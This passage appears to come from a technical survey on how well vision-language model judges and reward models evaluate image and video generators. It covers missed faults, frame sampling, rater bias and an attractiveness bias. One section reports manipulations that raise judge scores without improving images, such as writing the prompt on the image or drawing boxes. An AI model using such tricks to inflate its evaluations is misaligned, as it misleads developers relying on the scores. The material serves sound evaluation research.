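Kamath and colleagues also tested how the new method might age by running it with three versions of the Qwen VLM, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each version separated correct from incorrect images well for generators older than itself, but less well for newer ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA. They suggest that simple questions about single atoms are less sensitive to changes in how images look, but warn that larger changes could eventually affect Soft-TIFA too. Evaluators who switch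 from an object detector to a VLM therefore still need to repeat the human check.

Researchers still use the older suite, GenEval. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a November 2026 study of tuning, reports GenEval scores computed with the original Mask2Former detector.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 results scored by Qwen3-VL-8B and, on the same questions, by a second vision-language model, InternVL3.5-38B. Both suites check only what the prompt requests, so a generator that added sunset light to every image could still pass. To detect such habits, the study also used InternVL3.5-38B to answer four yes-or-no questions about each image, on visual styles the prompt had not requested.

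## What do vision-language model judges miss?

A VLM judge can replace most of the specialised models in a test suite. But if the judge misses a type of fault, an update that introduces that fault won't change the generator's score. How much a judge misses depends on which model is used as the judge, how the evaluator asks the question and, for video, which frames the judge receives.

### Four ways to ask

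*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes the example prompt "A red cat sitting on a blue chair". Given this prompt, a generator might draw a red cat on the floor beside a blue chair. An evaluator can have a judge assess this image in four common ways.

When asked for a single score, the judge sees the prompt and the image and gives a number, such as 7 out of 10. The number is easy to average, but it doesn't show why the image lost three points.

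In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two images and picks the better one, even if both are bad. In this example, it should prefer an image with the cat sitting on the chair. Judges sometimes favour an image because of its position in the pair, so evaluators usually run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time.

A checklist splits the prompt into yes/no questions. For a prompt describing a red cat sitting on a blue chair, Ban and colleagues' checklist has five: whether there is a cat, whether it is red, whether there is a chair, whether it is blue, and whether the cat is sitting on the chair. An image that fails one of them scores 0.8, and the evaluator can see which detail failed. Some questions depend on others. If there is no cat, the questions about its colour and position automatically count as "no", so a picture of an empty blue chair scores 0.4. Without this rule,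 a judge might answer "yes" to the question about the cat's colour because some other object is red.

The fourth way is VQAScore, which puts the whole prompt t into one question about the image x:

VQAScore(x, t) = P("Yes" | x, "Does this figure show '{t}'?").

A VLM gives every possible next word w a raw score z_w, and the probability of "Yes" is exp(z_Yes) / Σ_w exp(z_w). If "Yes" and "No" are the only likely answers, this probability depends on the difference between their raw scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Two images that would both get the answer "Yes" can therefore have different probabilities. The probability measures the VLM's confidence in one answer about the whole prompt, so 0.6 for the misplaced cat would not mean that 60% of the details were right.

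### A lean toward "yes"

To choose a judge for their checklists, Ban and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to generate one image for each of 100 prompts from real users. A human annotator answered all 1,810 checklist questions, 1,268 with "yes", 505 with "no" and 37 with "irrelevant". Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the annotator on 93.0% of the questions and Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9%.

A weaker judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered "yes" about 11 percentage points more often than the annotator did. It recognised 99% of the correct details but missed 51% of the wrong ones. The other two judges missed 15% to 19% of the wrong details.

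Overall accuracy hides this bias toward "yes" because most details were right. A judge that always said "yes" would answer 72% of the yes/no questions correctly, and Qwen3-VL-32B, with the error rates above, would answer about 85% correctly.

The lean also hides drift, in the same way as an imperfect labeller does in a bias audit. If p is the true share of details that are right, Qwen3-VL-32B would report

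apparent share = 0.99p + 0.51(1 − p) = 0.51 + 0.48p.

When an update lowers the true share from 90% to 80%, the reported share falls only from 94% to 89%, half the true drop. Using more images would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Small error rates also add up when a prompt has many details. The 310 prompts in Arena-T2I Hard have about 30 questions each. If a judge answers each question correctly 93% of the time and its errors are independent, it answers all 30 correctly for only about 11% of images. Its average score may still be useful, but it is too inaccurate to use for deciding whether an image satisfies an entire prompt.

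The score also depends on the questions in the checklist. When Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the checklists instead of Gemini 3 Pro, every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, although none moved more than one place in the ranking. A developer comparing two versions of a generator therefore needs to use the same checklist for both.

### Faults between frames

A video judge usually receives a few still frames instead of the whole clip. Suppose a five-second clip has 120 frames and the evaluator sends the judge eight of them, one in every 15. If a hand has a sixth finger for three frames, or an eighth of a second, the judge can see it only if a sampled frame falls within those three. For a fault that lasts L frames, with a gap of g frames between samples and L no larger than g, the chance that the sample misses it is

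P(missed) = 1 − L/g,

provided the fault is equally likely to start at any point. Here that is 1 − 3/15, or 80%. To be sure of including the fault, the evaluator would have to send every third frame, 40 in all.

If an update put such a fault at a random point in every video, it would show up in the sampled frames of about a fifth of the videos. The evaluator would notice a problem but underestimate how common it was. If the fault always came at the same point, between two sampled frames, the evaluator would miss it no matter how many videos were tested. Starting the sampling at a different frame in each video avoids this.

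Sampling frames more closely helps only where the evaluator does it. To assess motion and bodies, WorldJen gives its judge about every fifth frame, but only from the opening of a clip. Even there, the judge would miss a fault lasting three frames 40% of the time.

Some faults can't be seen in any single frame. If a lamp flickers once every 15 frames, all eight sampled frames show it in the same state, so the light looks steady. GPT-6.1 Sol always scored the broken videos in CodingVBench below their originals, but those videos had faults that changed a whole event, such as an actor who never moved. We can infer little from that result about how well it would detect brief faults.

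### Planted faults

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted faults to measure how often judges overlook them. Gemini 3 Pro Image made pictures for 750 prompts from existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote instructions for adding particular faults, and the image model edited the pictures to match. Annotators compared each edited image with its original, discarded faults that were too obvious and put harmless edits in a separate group. Khan and colleagues did the same with written answers to questions about images. The benchmark has 4,089 items of 40 kinds. Of these, 992 are harmless edits and 3,097 are degraded, 1,844 of them images.

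The four judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. When they scored images one at a time, they missed 32% to 56% of the degraded ones, depending on the judge and the instructions. For written answers, the range was 25% to 48%. The judges missed 18% to 36% of degraded images when comparing each with its original, and 22% to 30% when scoring each with the original as a reference.

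The judges most often missed physically implausible details, such as a shadow that points toward the light or a glass that falls and stays intact, in both single scoring and pairwise comparison. They were best at detecting incoherent scenes, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon. With a reference image, they had particular trouble with text errors, such as "COEFEE" on a shop sign.

Judges sometimes described a fault in their written explanation and then left the score unchanged, but counting those cases as detections lowered the miss rates only slightly. Letting judges reason more did not reliably help. For single scores on images, a medium amount of reasoning worked better than the maximum.

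The pairwise results look less impressive when the harmless edits are included. The table shows results for two of the judges on images. "Unaffected" means the edit did not change the score or verdict, which is an error for a degraded image but correct for a harmless edit. For the reference method, it means the edited image got a perfect score.

| Method | Gemini, degraded images unaffected | Gemini, harmless edits unaffected | Qwen, degraded images unaffected | Qwen, harmless edits unaffected |
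|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, plain instructions | 46.2% | 54.7% | 54.8% | 68.3% |
| Single score, separate aspects and a rubric | 32.1% | 39.6% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| Pairwise, plain instructions | 31.5% | 27.1% | 32.8% | 20.3% |
| Pairwise, separate aspects | 17.7% | 14.2% | 25.9% | 19.0% |
| Score with the original as reference | 21.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 33.0% |

A perfect judge's verdicts would be unaffected for 0% of degraded images and 100% of harmless edits. A judge that reacted to any edit, whether or not it did harm, would have the same figure for both. The actual figures are much closer to the second pattern. Gemini's pairwise verdicts on separate aspects were unaffected for only 14% of harmless edits. In the other 86%, it treated one image as better although the annotators had found no reason to.

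Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison with each aspect scored separately because it missed the fewest faults. Some of that advantage may come from judges' general tendency to find differences. Editing could also leave slight traces, such as softer detail, that make a judge prefer the untouched original without detecting the planted fault. Scoring aspects separately lowers the miss rate partly by definition, because a change in any relevant aspect counts as detection.

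The misses are firmer evidence than the detections, because if a score doesn't change, the fault had no effect on it. But the rates describe subtle faults, because the annotators had removed the obvious ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the instructions for the faults it later judged, so its lead over the other judges may not hold for faults from another source.

When Khan and colleagues replaced the original image with a different correct picture for the same prompt, Gemini's miss rate fell from 21.7% to 16.5%, and Qwen's from 27.8% to 17.3%. A near-identical reference may make a judge more likely to declare a match. If so, it would be better to compare a tuned generator's image with one its reference model made from a different seed.

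### Changes that raise the score

Judges can also respond to changes that should not matter. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked eight VLMs to score how well 500 DALL-E 3 images matched their prompts. They then altered the images in ways that did not improve the match and had the judges score them again. Some changes affected only the look of the image, such as its brightness, while others added text or drew boxes around the objects.

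The table shows the lowest and highest changes in average score across five kinds of scene. It covers only four kinds for keywords and boxes, because Hwang and colleagues did not apply those to outdoor scenes.

| Change to the image | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher brightness | −0.1% to +6.4% | −2.2% to +13.7% | 0.0% to +4.9% |
| Adjusted midtones (gamma) | −0.9% to +7.3% | +0.1% to +15.4% | +0.3% to +4.2% |
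| Black border | +1.6% to +11.1% | −6.1% to +13.7% | +0.8% to +5.2% |
| The words "Reference Image" | −1.7% to +6.0% | −7.6% to −0.4% | −2.2% to +1.0% |
| One keyword from the prompt | +0.3% to +6.4% | −1.2% to +9.7% | +2.9% to +8.1% |
| The whole prompt as text | +4.0% to +7.0% | +7.5% to +44.1% | +5.8% to +12.6% |
| Boxes around objects | −1.5% to +18.0% | +5.7% to +80.2% | −6.9% to +5.3% |

Writing the whole prompt on the image was the only change that raised scores for every judge in every kind of scene. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a smaller and older model, it more than doubled the average for animals and indoor scenes. Some percentage increases look large because the starting scores were low. For example, GPT-4o's 80% increase for boxes in indoor scenes was a rise from 1.14 to 2.05 points.

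The smaller effects are less certain. Hwang and colleagues count a manipulation as successful if it raises the average score at all, which gives success rates of 68% against GPT-4o and 65% against GPT-4o-mini. A manipulation with no effect would raise the average score about half the time by chance. A beauty filter on images of people raised the scores from four judges and lowered those from the other four, so this test does not show that the judges share a preference for filtered faces.

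Brightness and midtones matter more for drift than text and boxes do, even though their effects are smaller, because an update could plausibly change the lighting of every image. GPT-4.1's average score for images of people rose from 1.65 to 1.72 when Hwang and colleagues brightened the images. A generator that began producing brighter images could gain the same amount without following prompts any better, and a developer comparing close versions might mistake the gain for progress.

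Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes that did not affect the match with the prompt, but this barely helped. The score gain from higher brightness rose from 5.9% to 6.2%, and the gain from a black border fell from 10.4% to 10.1%. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the border's effect to 7.4%, but boxes, which had lowered scores by 1.0%, now raised them by 4.1%. Pairwise comparisons were also vulnerable. In four of the five kinds of scene, a set of images that had won no more often than its rival won more often after the manipulation.

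### What people value, and bodies that bend the wrong way

A judge whose overall ratings resemble people's may still reach them differently. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (AAAI 2026), Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images from 14 open generators. For each pair, one rater said which image was better overall and on each of six attributes: aesthetics, visual artefacts, anatomy, composition, style and the presence of the requested objects. Five general VLMs made the same comparisons.

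The judges agreed best with people on whether the requested objects were present. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.50 for objects, 0.35 for artefacts and 0.34 for style. But the presence of objects was the only attribute whose ratings did not correlate strongly with people's overall ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings, by contrast, closely followed its ratings for objects.

GPT-4o's ratings for the six attributes correlated only weakly with one another, whereas people's ratings showed clearer correlations, such as between anatomy and artefacts. Parthasarathy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-4o assesses images differently from people. Random error in GPT-4o's ratings could also contribute, because it weakens correlations. The correlations in people's ratings may also be inflated, if raters who liked an image overall scored it higher on every attribute.

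The anatomy test gives clearer evidence of a weakness. Parthasarathy and colleagues used a 3D model of the human body to render figures, half with normal joint positions and half with impossible ones. Judges had to classify each figure as correct or distorted, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Judge | Anatomy, accuracy | Direction of objects, accuracy | Style, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2% | 99% | 79% |
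| Best model trained for the task | 57.6% | 91.2% | 81.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.8% | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Training brought models close to the human evaluator on direction and slightly above on style, but hardly helped with anatomy. The general VLMs often marked energetic poses, such as running or kicking a ball, as impossible. When Parthasarathy and colleagues had them estimate the joint angles first, the estimates were reasonable, but their accuracy in judging whether a body could hold the pose stayed between 46% and 54%.

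A judge with this habit could reward drift. If a tuned generator began to draw people standing still instead of running, the judge would flag fewer bodies as distorted, even if the true number of distorted bodies had not changed. However, the rendered figures are simpler than generated pictures, and the test does not cover faults such as extra fingers or merged limbs.

### How far newer models have come

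The judges in the anatomy test date from 2024, and the strongest in Hwang and colleagues' test dates from early 2025. Current models are far better at many visual tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, gives some idea of how reliably they handle simple ones. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

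The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The highest score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that more reasoning did not reliably improve their judges.

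The top five models succeeded on every family at least once when given several tries, so many of their failures were intermittent rather than consistent. An evaluator could correct some of these failures by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This would not correct a judge that always scores brighter images higher.

These figures don't translate directly into error rates for judging. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so their exam is harder than a random set of easy questions. But a model that is asked about steam knows where to look, while a model that is asked to rate an image has to find the fault itself. A checklist can direct the model only to faults that its author has thought of.

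The near-chance results on anatomy and the exact effects of text and boxes on GPT-4o are the most likely to be out of date. Citing either as a limit of current judges would be wrong without repeating the test. In Khan and colleagues' more recent results, judges still missed many planted faults, especially physical ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since then, so the miss rates may have fallen. But newer judges can still accept bad output, as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in CodingVBench.

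### Judges trained to score video

Developers can train a VLM on people's ratings instead of prompting a general one. VideoScore2, a judge of generated video trained this way, writes out its reasoning and gives separate scores for visual quality, match to the prompt, and physical and common-sense consistency. Training can teach a judge what raters care about, but the judge may also learn habits the raters share, and training cannot restore detail missing from the sampled frames.

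One way to test such a judge is to have it pick the best of several videos for each prompt, then check whether VBench scores the chosen videos higher than random ones. A higher VBench score would show that the judge and VBench tend to rate the same videos highly, but not necessarily that those videos are better. VBench gives high marks for steadiness, so a trained judge that gave high scores to nearly motionless clips could also raise the VBench total, even if viewers liked the chosen videos less.

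Parthasarathy and colleagues' test of aesthetic judgement shows that agreement between models can be misleading. They took their "correct" ratings from AesExpert, a model that scores the aesthetic quality of images. The human evaluator's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with AesExpert's, while those of a VLM trained on AesExpert's scores reached 0.85. The trained VLM predicted AesExpert's scores better than a person did, but that doesn't make it a better judge of beauty. Where AesExpert's scores differ from people's, a VLM that matches AesExpert more closely will agree less with people.

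Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's choices avoids this problem. Ban and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to compare versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, then collected 1,899 votes from people who compared one version with six others without seeing the judge's verdicts. The votes favoured the same version as the judge in all six comparisons, including a fairly close one in which people preferred it to the untuned generator only 55.9% of the time.

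## Why do judges and reward models prefer the same images?

A judge and a reward model may choose the same image because it is better, or because both respond to something unrelated to quality, such as an attractive face. The second kind of shared preference makes the two scores agree more but makes each less accurate. Suppose each score is the sum of an image's true quality and its own random noise, which varies as much as quality does. The correlation between the scores is then 0.50, and each has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. If both scores also include the attractiveness of the face, which varies just as much but independently of quality, the correlation between them rises to 0.67, while each score's correlation with quality falls to 0.58.

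Shared preferences can come from the encoders that scoring models are built on, the preference data used to train them, or habits common among the people who supplied that data. Comparing a reward model with its original encoder helps separate these causes. If the encoder already has the preference, the preference data did not create it. If the preference appears only after training on people's choices, it more likely comes from the data or the people.

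### The same encoders

PickScore, HPS v2, the LAION aesthetic predictor and MPS (another reward model trained on human choices) all build on CLIP, while ImageReward builds on BLIP. Three of the 16 dimensions in the VBench benchmark also use CLIP or the LAION predictor. The reward model HPSv3 started from Qwen2-VL, and the GenEval 2 benchmark uses a later Qwen model as its judge. Models with a common origin may make the same errors, although the common origin doesn't prove that they do.

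Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, presented at ICCV 2025, argue that CLIP and BLIP pass on one such error: low scores for images with more detail than the prompt mentions. They divide the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t and the part it adds:

I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t).

They then approximate the CLIP score as

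CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v)).

Suppose the text contains 4 units of information. A plain image also contains 4 units, 3 of which match the text, so its score is 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. A richer image matches 3.5 units and adds 6 that are not in the text, so its score is 3.5/√(4 × 9.5) ≈ 0.57. The richer image fits the prompt better but scores lower. This is more an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP compares the directions of two embeddings and doesn't measure amounts of information.

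The measured scores only partly support the argument. Ba and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, first from basic prompts and then from prompts that a language model had made more detailed.

| Score | Basic prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP, image-text matching | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPS v2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
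| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

CLIP, BLIP and ImageReward scores fell clearly, but HPS v2 and PickScore barely changed. The LAION predictor's score rose, even though the predictor uses CLIP's image embeddings. The predictor ignores the prompt, so this result fits the idea that the penalty comes from comparing the image with the text.

In a second test, Ba and colleagues paired detailed images with images that people had preferred in Pick-a-Pic. PickScore gave the detailed image the higher score 75% of the time and HPS v2 72%, compared with 58% for ImageReward and 53% for CLIP. Training on human choices seems to have removed much of the error from PickScore and HPS v2. However, the study counted the detailed image as better without asking people about each pair, and the two kinds of image came from different generators. The evidence for a shared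 preference for plainer images is strong for CLIP and BLIP but weaker for the reward models built on them.

### The same preference data

Some reward models with different encoders learned from overlapping data. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on a dataset that took 30% of its images from HPD v2, the dataset used to train HPS v2. A bias in HPD v2 can therefore affect both models, even though HPS v2 started from CLIP and HPSv3 from a VLM. HPD v2 and ImageReward's data also both took prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection.

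A few annotators can also have a large influence on a preference dataset. According to Wu and colleagues, the HPD v2 training set has 107,515 groups of four images, and a single annotator ranked each group, so no second opinion offset that person's taste. If the 57 contractors shared the work equally, each ranked about 1,900 groups, or more than 11,000 comparisons.

For most of the new comparisons in HPSv3's data, 9 to 19 people judged each pair. Before starting, they had to agree with a group of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Ma and colleagues then kept only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' agreement. These steps remove careless answers, but they also remove the pairs on which tastes differ. About 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40, and their instructions told them to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as how closely the image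 matched the text.

Ma and colleagues found that the LAION predictor was strongly biased toward oil paintings, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 rated images and used it to choose photographs for their dataset. This corrected the bias, but the photographs the new predictor chose still reflected the taste of the people who had rated its training images.

*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested what preference training does when a user wants an image that most people would find ugly. A VLM rewrote 300 ordinary captions to request features that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. Ten generators made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. Scoring models then chose which image in each pair better matched the rewritten prompt. A large Qwen model supplied the correct answers, and its ratings agreed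 closely with people's (weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Scoring model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |

The deliberately unbeautiful image was the correct answer in nearly all the pairs, so a model that always chose it would have had high accuracy. But ranking the models by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5, produces the same order as ranking them by accuracy. CLIP and BLIP could recognise the requested image, but the reward models built on them did worse, which suggests that the problem comes from preference training rather than the encoders. The evidence is weaker for HPSv3 because the comparison did not include its base model, Qwen2-VL, before preference training.

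A more controlled test changed only the emotion on a face. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces, edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, and gave each scoring model a prompt describing the negative emotion. When the prompt described an angry face, BLIP chose the angry image 96% of the time, HPS v2 70%, ImageReward 55% and HPSv3 only 19%.

HPSv3 also gave low scores to work by professionals. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure and wrote prompts that asked for those effects. HPSv3 scored clean generated images of the same subjects 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, below the scores of most modern image generators on the HPSv3 leaderboard. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so a scoring model could recognise their content.

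### A habit shared by raters

Collecting data from new raters will not remove a habit that most people share. Mannering and colleagues looked for one such habit, a preference for attractive faces, in people, leaderboards, reward models and generators.

They recruited 51 people online and analysed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Two faces in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, but participants believed that AI had generated all four. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". All participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

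Mannering and colleagues based their main analysis on only the two real photographs in each set, because neither could contain generation faults. For each participant, they averaged how much more attractive the higher-ranked photograph was than the lower-ranked one. People tended to rank the more attractive face higher, both when asked about aesthetics (p = 0.0006) and when asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018). The tendency was weaker when they were asked about fidelity (p = 0.028 for the difference).

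Although the participants made hundreds of rankings, the tests are based on only 47 people. The evidence that the habit exists is fairly strong, but the difference between the instructions is less certain. Because the ranking came first, people may have rated the faces they ranked highly as more attractive to be consistent. Real photographs also vary in lighting and pose, and a flattering portrait can be both a better photograph and a more attractive one. Celebrity portraits leave out much of the ordinary variation in faces and photographs.

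### From rankings to leaderboards

Public leaderboards such as LMArena show users two images, record which one they prefer and turn the choices into Elo ratings. If one generator leads another by D points, its expected win rate is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale.

Mannering and colleagues used the participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard. From each set of four faces, they matched the less attractive real photograph against the more attractive generated image. They ran 10,000 simulations with the matches in random order. The generated images finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. Among participants who had ranked by fidelity, the lead was still 117 points.

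They also ran the reverse comparison, with the more attractive real photographs against the less attractive generated images. The real photographs won 52% of comparisons, a lead of only 12 points. But the two results are not directly comparable, because the real faces in this test were only 9.8 points more attractive on the 100-point scale, while the generated faces in the first test were 33.8 points more attractive.

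A straight line through the two results gives about 3 Elo points per point of attractiveness, and a lead of about 19 Elo points for the generated images when the faces are equally attractive. We can't tell from two results whether the relationship is linear, but this calculation suggests that attractiveness accounts for most of the 124 points. Mannering and colleagues also tested other gaps and found the same general trend, with some irregularity.

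The simulation may still exaggerate the effect. A generated face with misshapen eyes would probably get a low attractiveness rating, so picking the more attractive image also tends to mean picking the one with fewer faults. Real leaderboards also include many prompts without faces. *BAFIS* (2026), which collected human comparisons of several generators, found that FLUX.1 Dev's skew toward female faces did not raise its Elo score. That result concerns gender, not attractiveness, but it shows that a skew in the faces a generator produces doesn't always improve its ranking.

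### From rankings to reward models

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits with a model that can strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time. They made four edits of random strength to each portrait for each of 40 attributes, including "attractive", "young" and "wearing hat", which gave 16,000 images. They scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how closely the score followed the strength of each edit.

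| Scoring model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Outside its top five, so at most 0.31 in size | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | Outside its top five, so at most 0.27 in size | Heavy make-up (−0.33) |

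CLIP is the most useful control, because PickScore, HPS v2.1 and MPS all started from it. Their correlations are much stronger than CLIP's, which suggests that training on human choices created or greatly increased the preference. HPSv3 has a similar preference despite its different encoder. The aesthetic predictor is a less clear control. Mannering and colleagues treat it as a model without human preference data, but it was trained on people's ratings of images. Its result suggests that the preference depends on which images people judge and what instructions they are given.

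ImageReward's lower correlation would fit that explanation, because its annotators rated each image's fidelity and fit to the prompt before ranking it. When Mannering and colleagues replaced the fixed caption with a description of each image, ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness disappeared, while the other four reward models' correlations generally shrank but remained. But ImageReward also has a different encoder and different training images, so the instructions to annotators may not be the reason.

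The editing model may have changed more than one attribute at a time. In CelebA-HQ, "attractive" is a yes-or-no label that people assigned to photographs, and editing a face to be more "attractive" could also make it younger or its skin smoother. PickScore's correlations with "young" (0.56) and "oval face" (0.55) were almost as strong as its correlation with "attractive".

Mannering and colleagues tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, which avoid problems with the editing model. They used only HPSv3 because the other reward models had learned mainly from generated images. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of face photographs with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. Attractiveness could therefore account for about 12% of the variation in the scores. This share is modest, but tuning can turn even a slight preference into a large shift.

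### From reward models to generated faces

Mannering and colleagues used ReNO to see what happens when a generator's images are optimised for the reward. ReNO leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts the starting noise to raise the finished image's score. They optimised 5,000 images for each generator over 20 steps, using the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and the reward model HPS v2.1.

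Images from the generator PixArt-α started with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the generator had followed the prompt. After optimisation, the average was 0.87 and the faces contradicted the prompt, but the HPS v2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. For SDXL-Turbo, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69 and the HPS v2.1 score from 0.282 to 0.309.

The attractiveness scores come from a model that Mannering and colleagues trained on CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500. It agreed with CelebA's labels on 81% of held-out photographs. Its training photographs were real, so it may score generated faces higher partly because their skin is smooth. The change for PixArt-α is probably too large for this to explain all of it, and the published examples show the faces becoming conventionally attractive. Having people rate the images from before and after would settle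 how large the change was.

Tuning the generators' weights had a similar effect. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. The faces' predicted attractiveness rose, and they became younger and more often female. Abdel Magid and colleagues also report racial and sexual shifts under reward optimisation.

### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove attractiveness from the score after training. For an image with score S and predicted attractiveness A, the corrected score is

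Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁.

They chose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ).

The first term keeps the corrected score close to the original. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

They generated 10,000 images with each of five generators, used 1,000 to set the correction and tested it on the other 9,000. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of four reward models and five generators, correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before correction and were no higher than 0.11 afterward.

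The correction barely changes a generator's average score, which limits its use for comparing generators. Mannering and colleagues set β₀ and β₁ separately for each generator, and because adding a constant doesn't affect the mutual information, the best β₁ is the one that makes the average adjustment zero. If a generator drew every face as more attractive after tuning, it would keep any resulting advantage in its average score. To remove that advantage, an evaluator would have to use the same β₀ and β₁ for the versions before and after tuning.

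The correction can also remove real differences in quality from the scores, since badly drawn faces tend to look less attractive. A lower correlation does not show that the corrected scores agree better with people's judgements of fidelity. The method also requires someone to know about the unwanted preference and have a model that measures it.

### Whose habits

Raters' preferences vary. Cai and colleagues, for example, found opposite gender preferences in HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic. Tests with narrower groups of raters show how far a general reward model's scores can be from a particular group's preferences.

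*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) studies cultural expectations that a prompt leaves unstated, such as a sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. It uses 3,323 image pairs from CulturalFrames, a benchmark covering ten countries. Human ratings indicated which image in each pair was more culturally appropriate.

| Scoring model | Chose the culturally preferred image |
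|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.6% |
| PickScore | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% |
| VQAScore | 76.8% |
| Reward model trained on cultural preferences | 83.5% |

CLIPScore did little better than guessing. PickScore did better but still chose wrongly in almost a third of the pairs, so general preference data seems to help somewhat with cultural details. Chang and Chen trained their own model on pairs from the same benchmark and instructed it to look for cultural details, so the comparison favours it. They also removed pairs with similar human ratings, so accuracy would probably be lower on subtler cases.

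*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) worked with three disability organisations. One serves people with vision impairments in Kenya, and the other two serve people of short stature, one in Kenya and one in the United States. Each organisation first collected photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. A representative then rated generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a separate scoring model on each community's ratings.

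They tested the models on new images with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the three communities, HPS v2 scored 0.14, 0.02 and 0.17, CLIPScore scored 0.10, 0.02 and 0.13, and the community models scored 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. For the first community, the gain over HPS v2 is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. Each community's ratings came from one representative, so a community model may also have learned that person's individual taste.

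CLIPScore and HPS v2 could therefore both miss the same change. If an update made a generator's images of blind students in Kenya less like what their community wanted, neither score would reliably fall, and the agreement between the scores would falsely reassure evaluators.

### Does popular taste count as drift?

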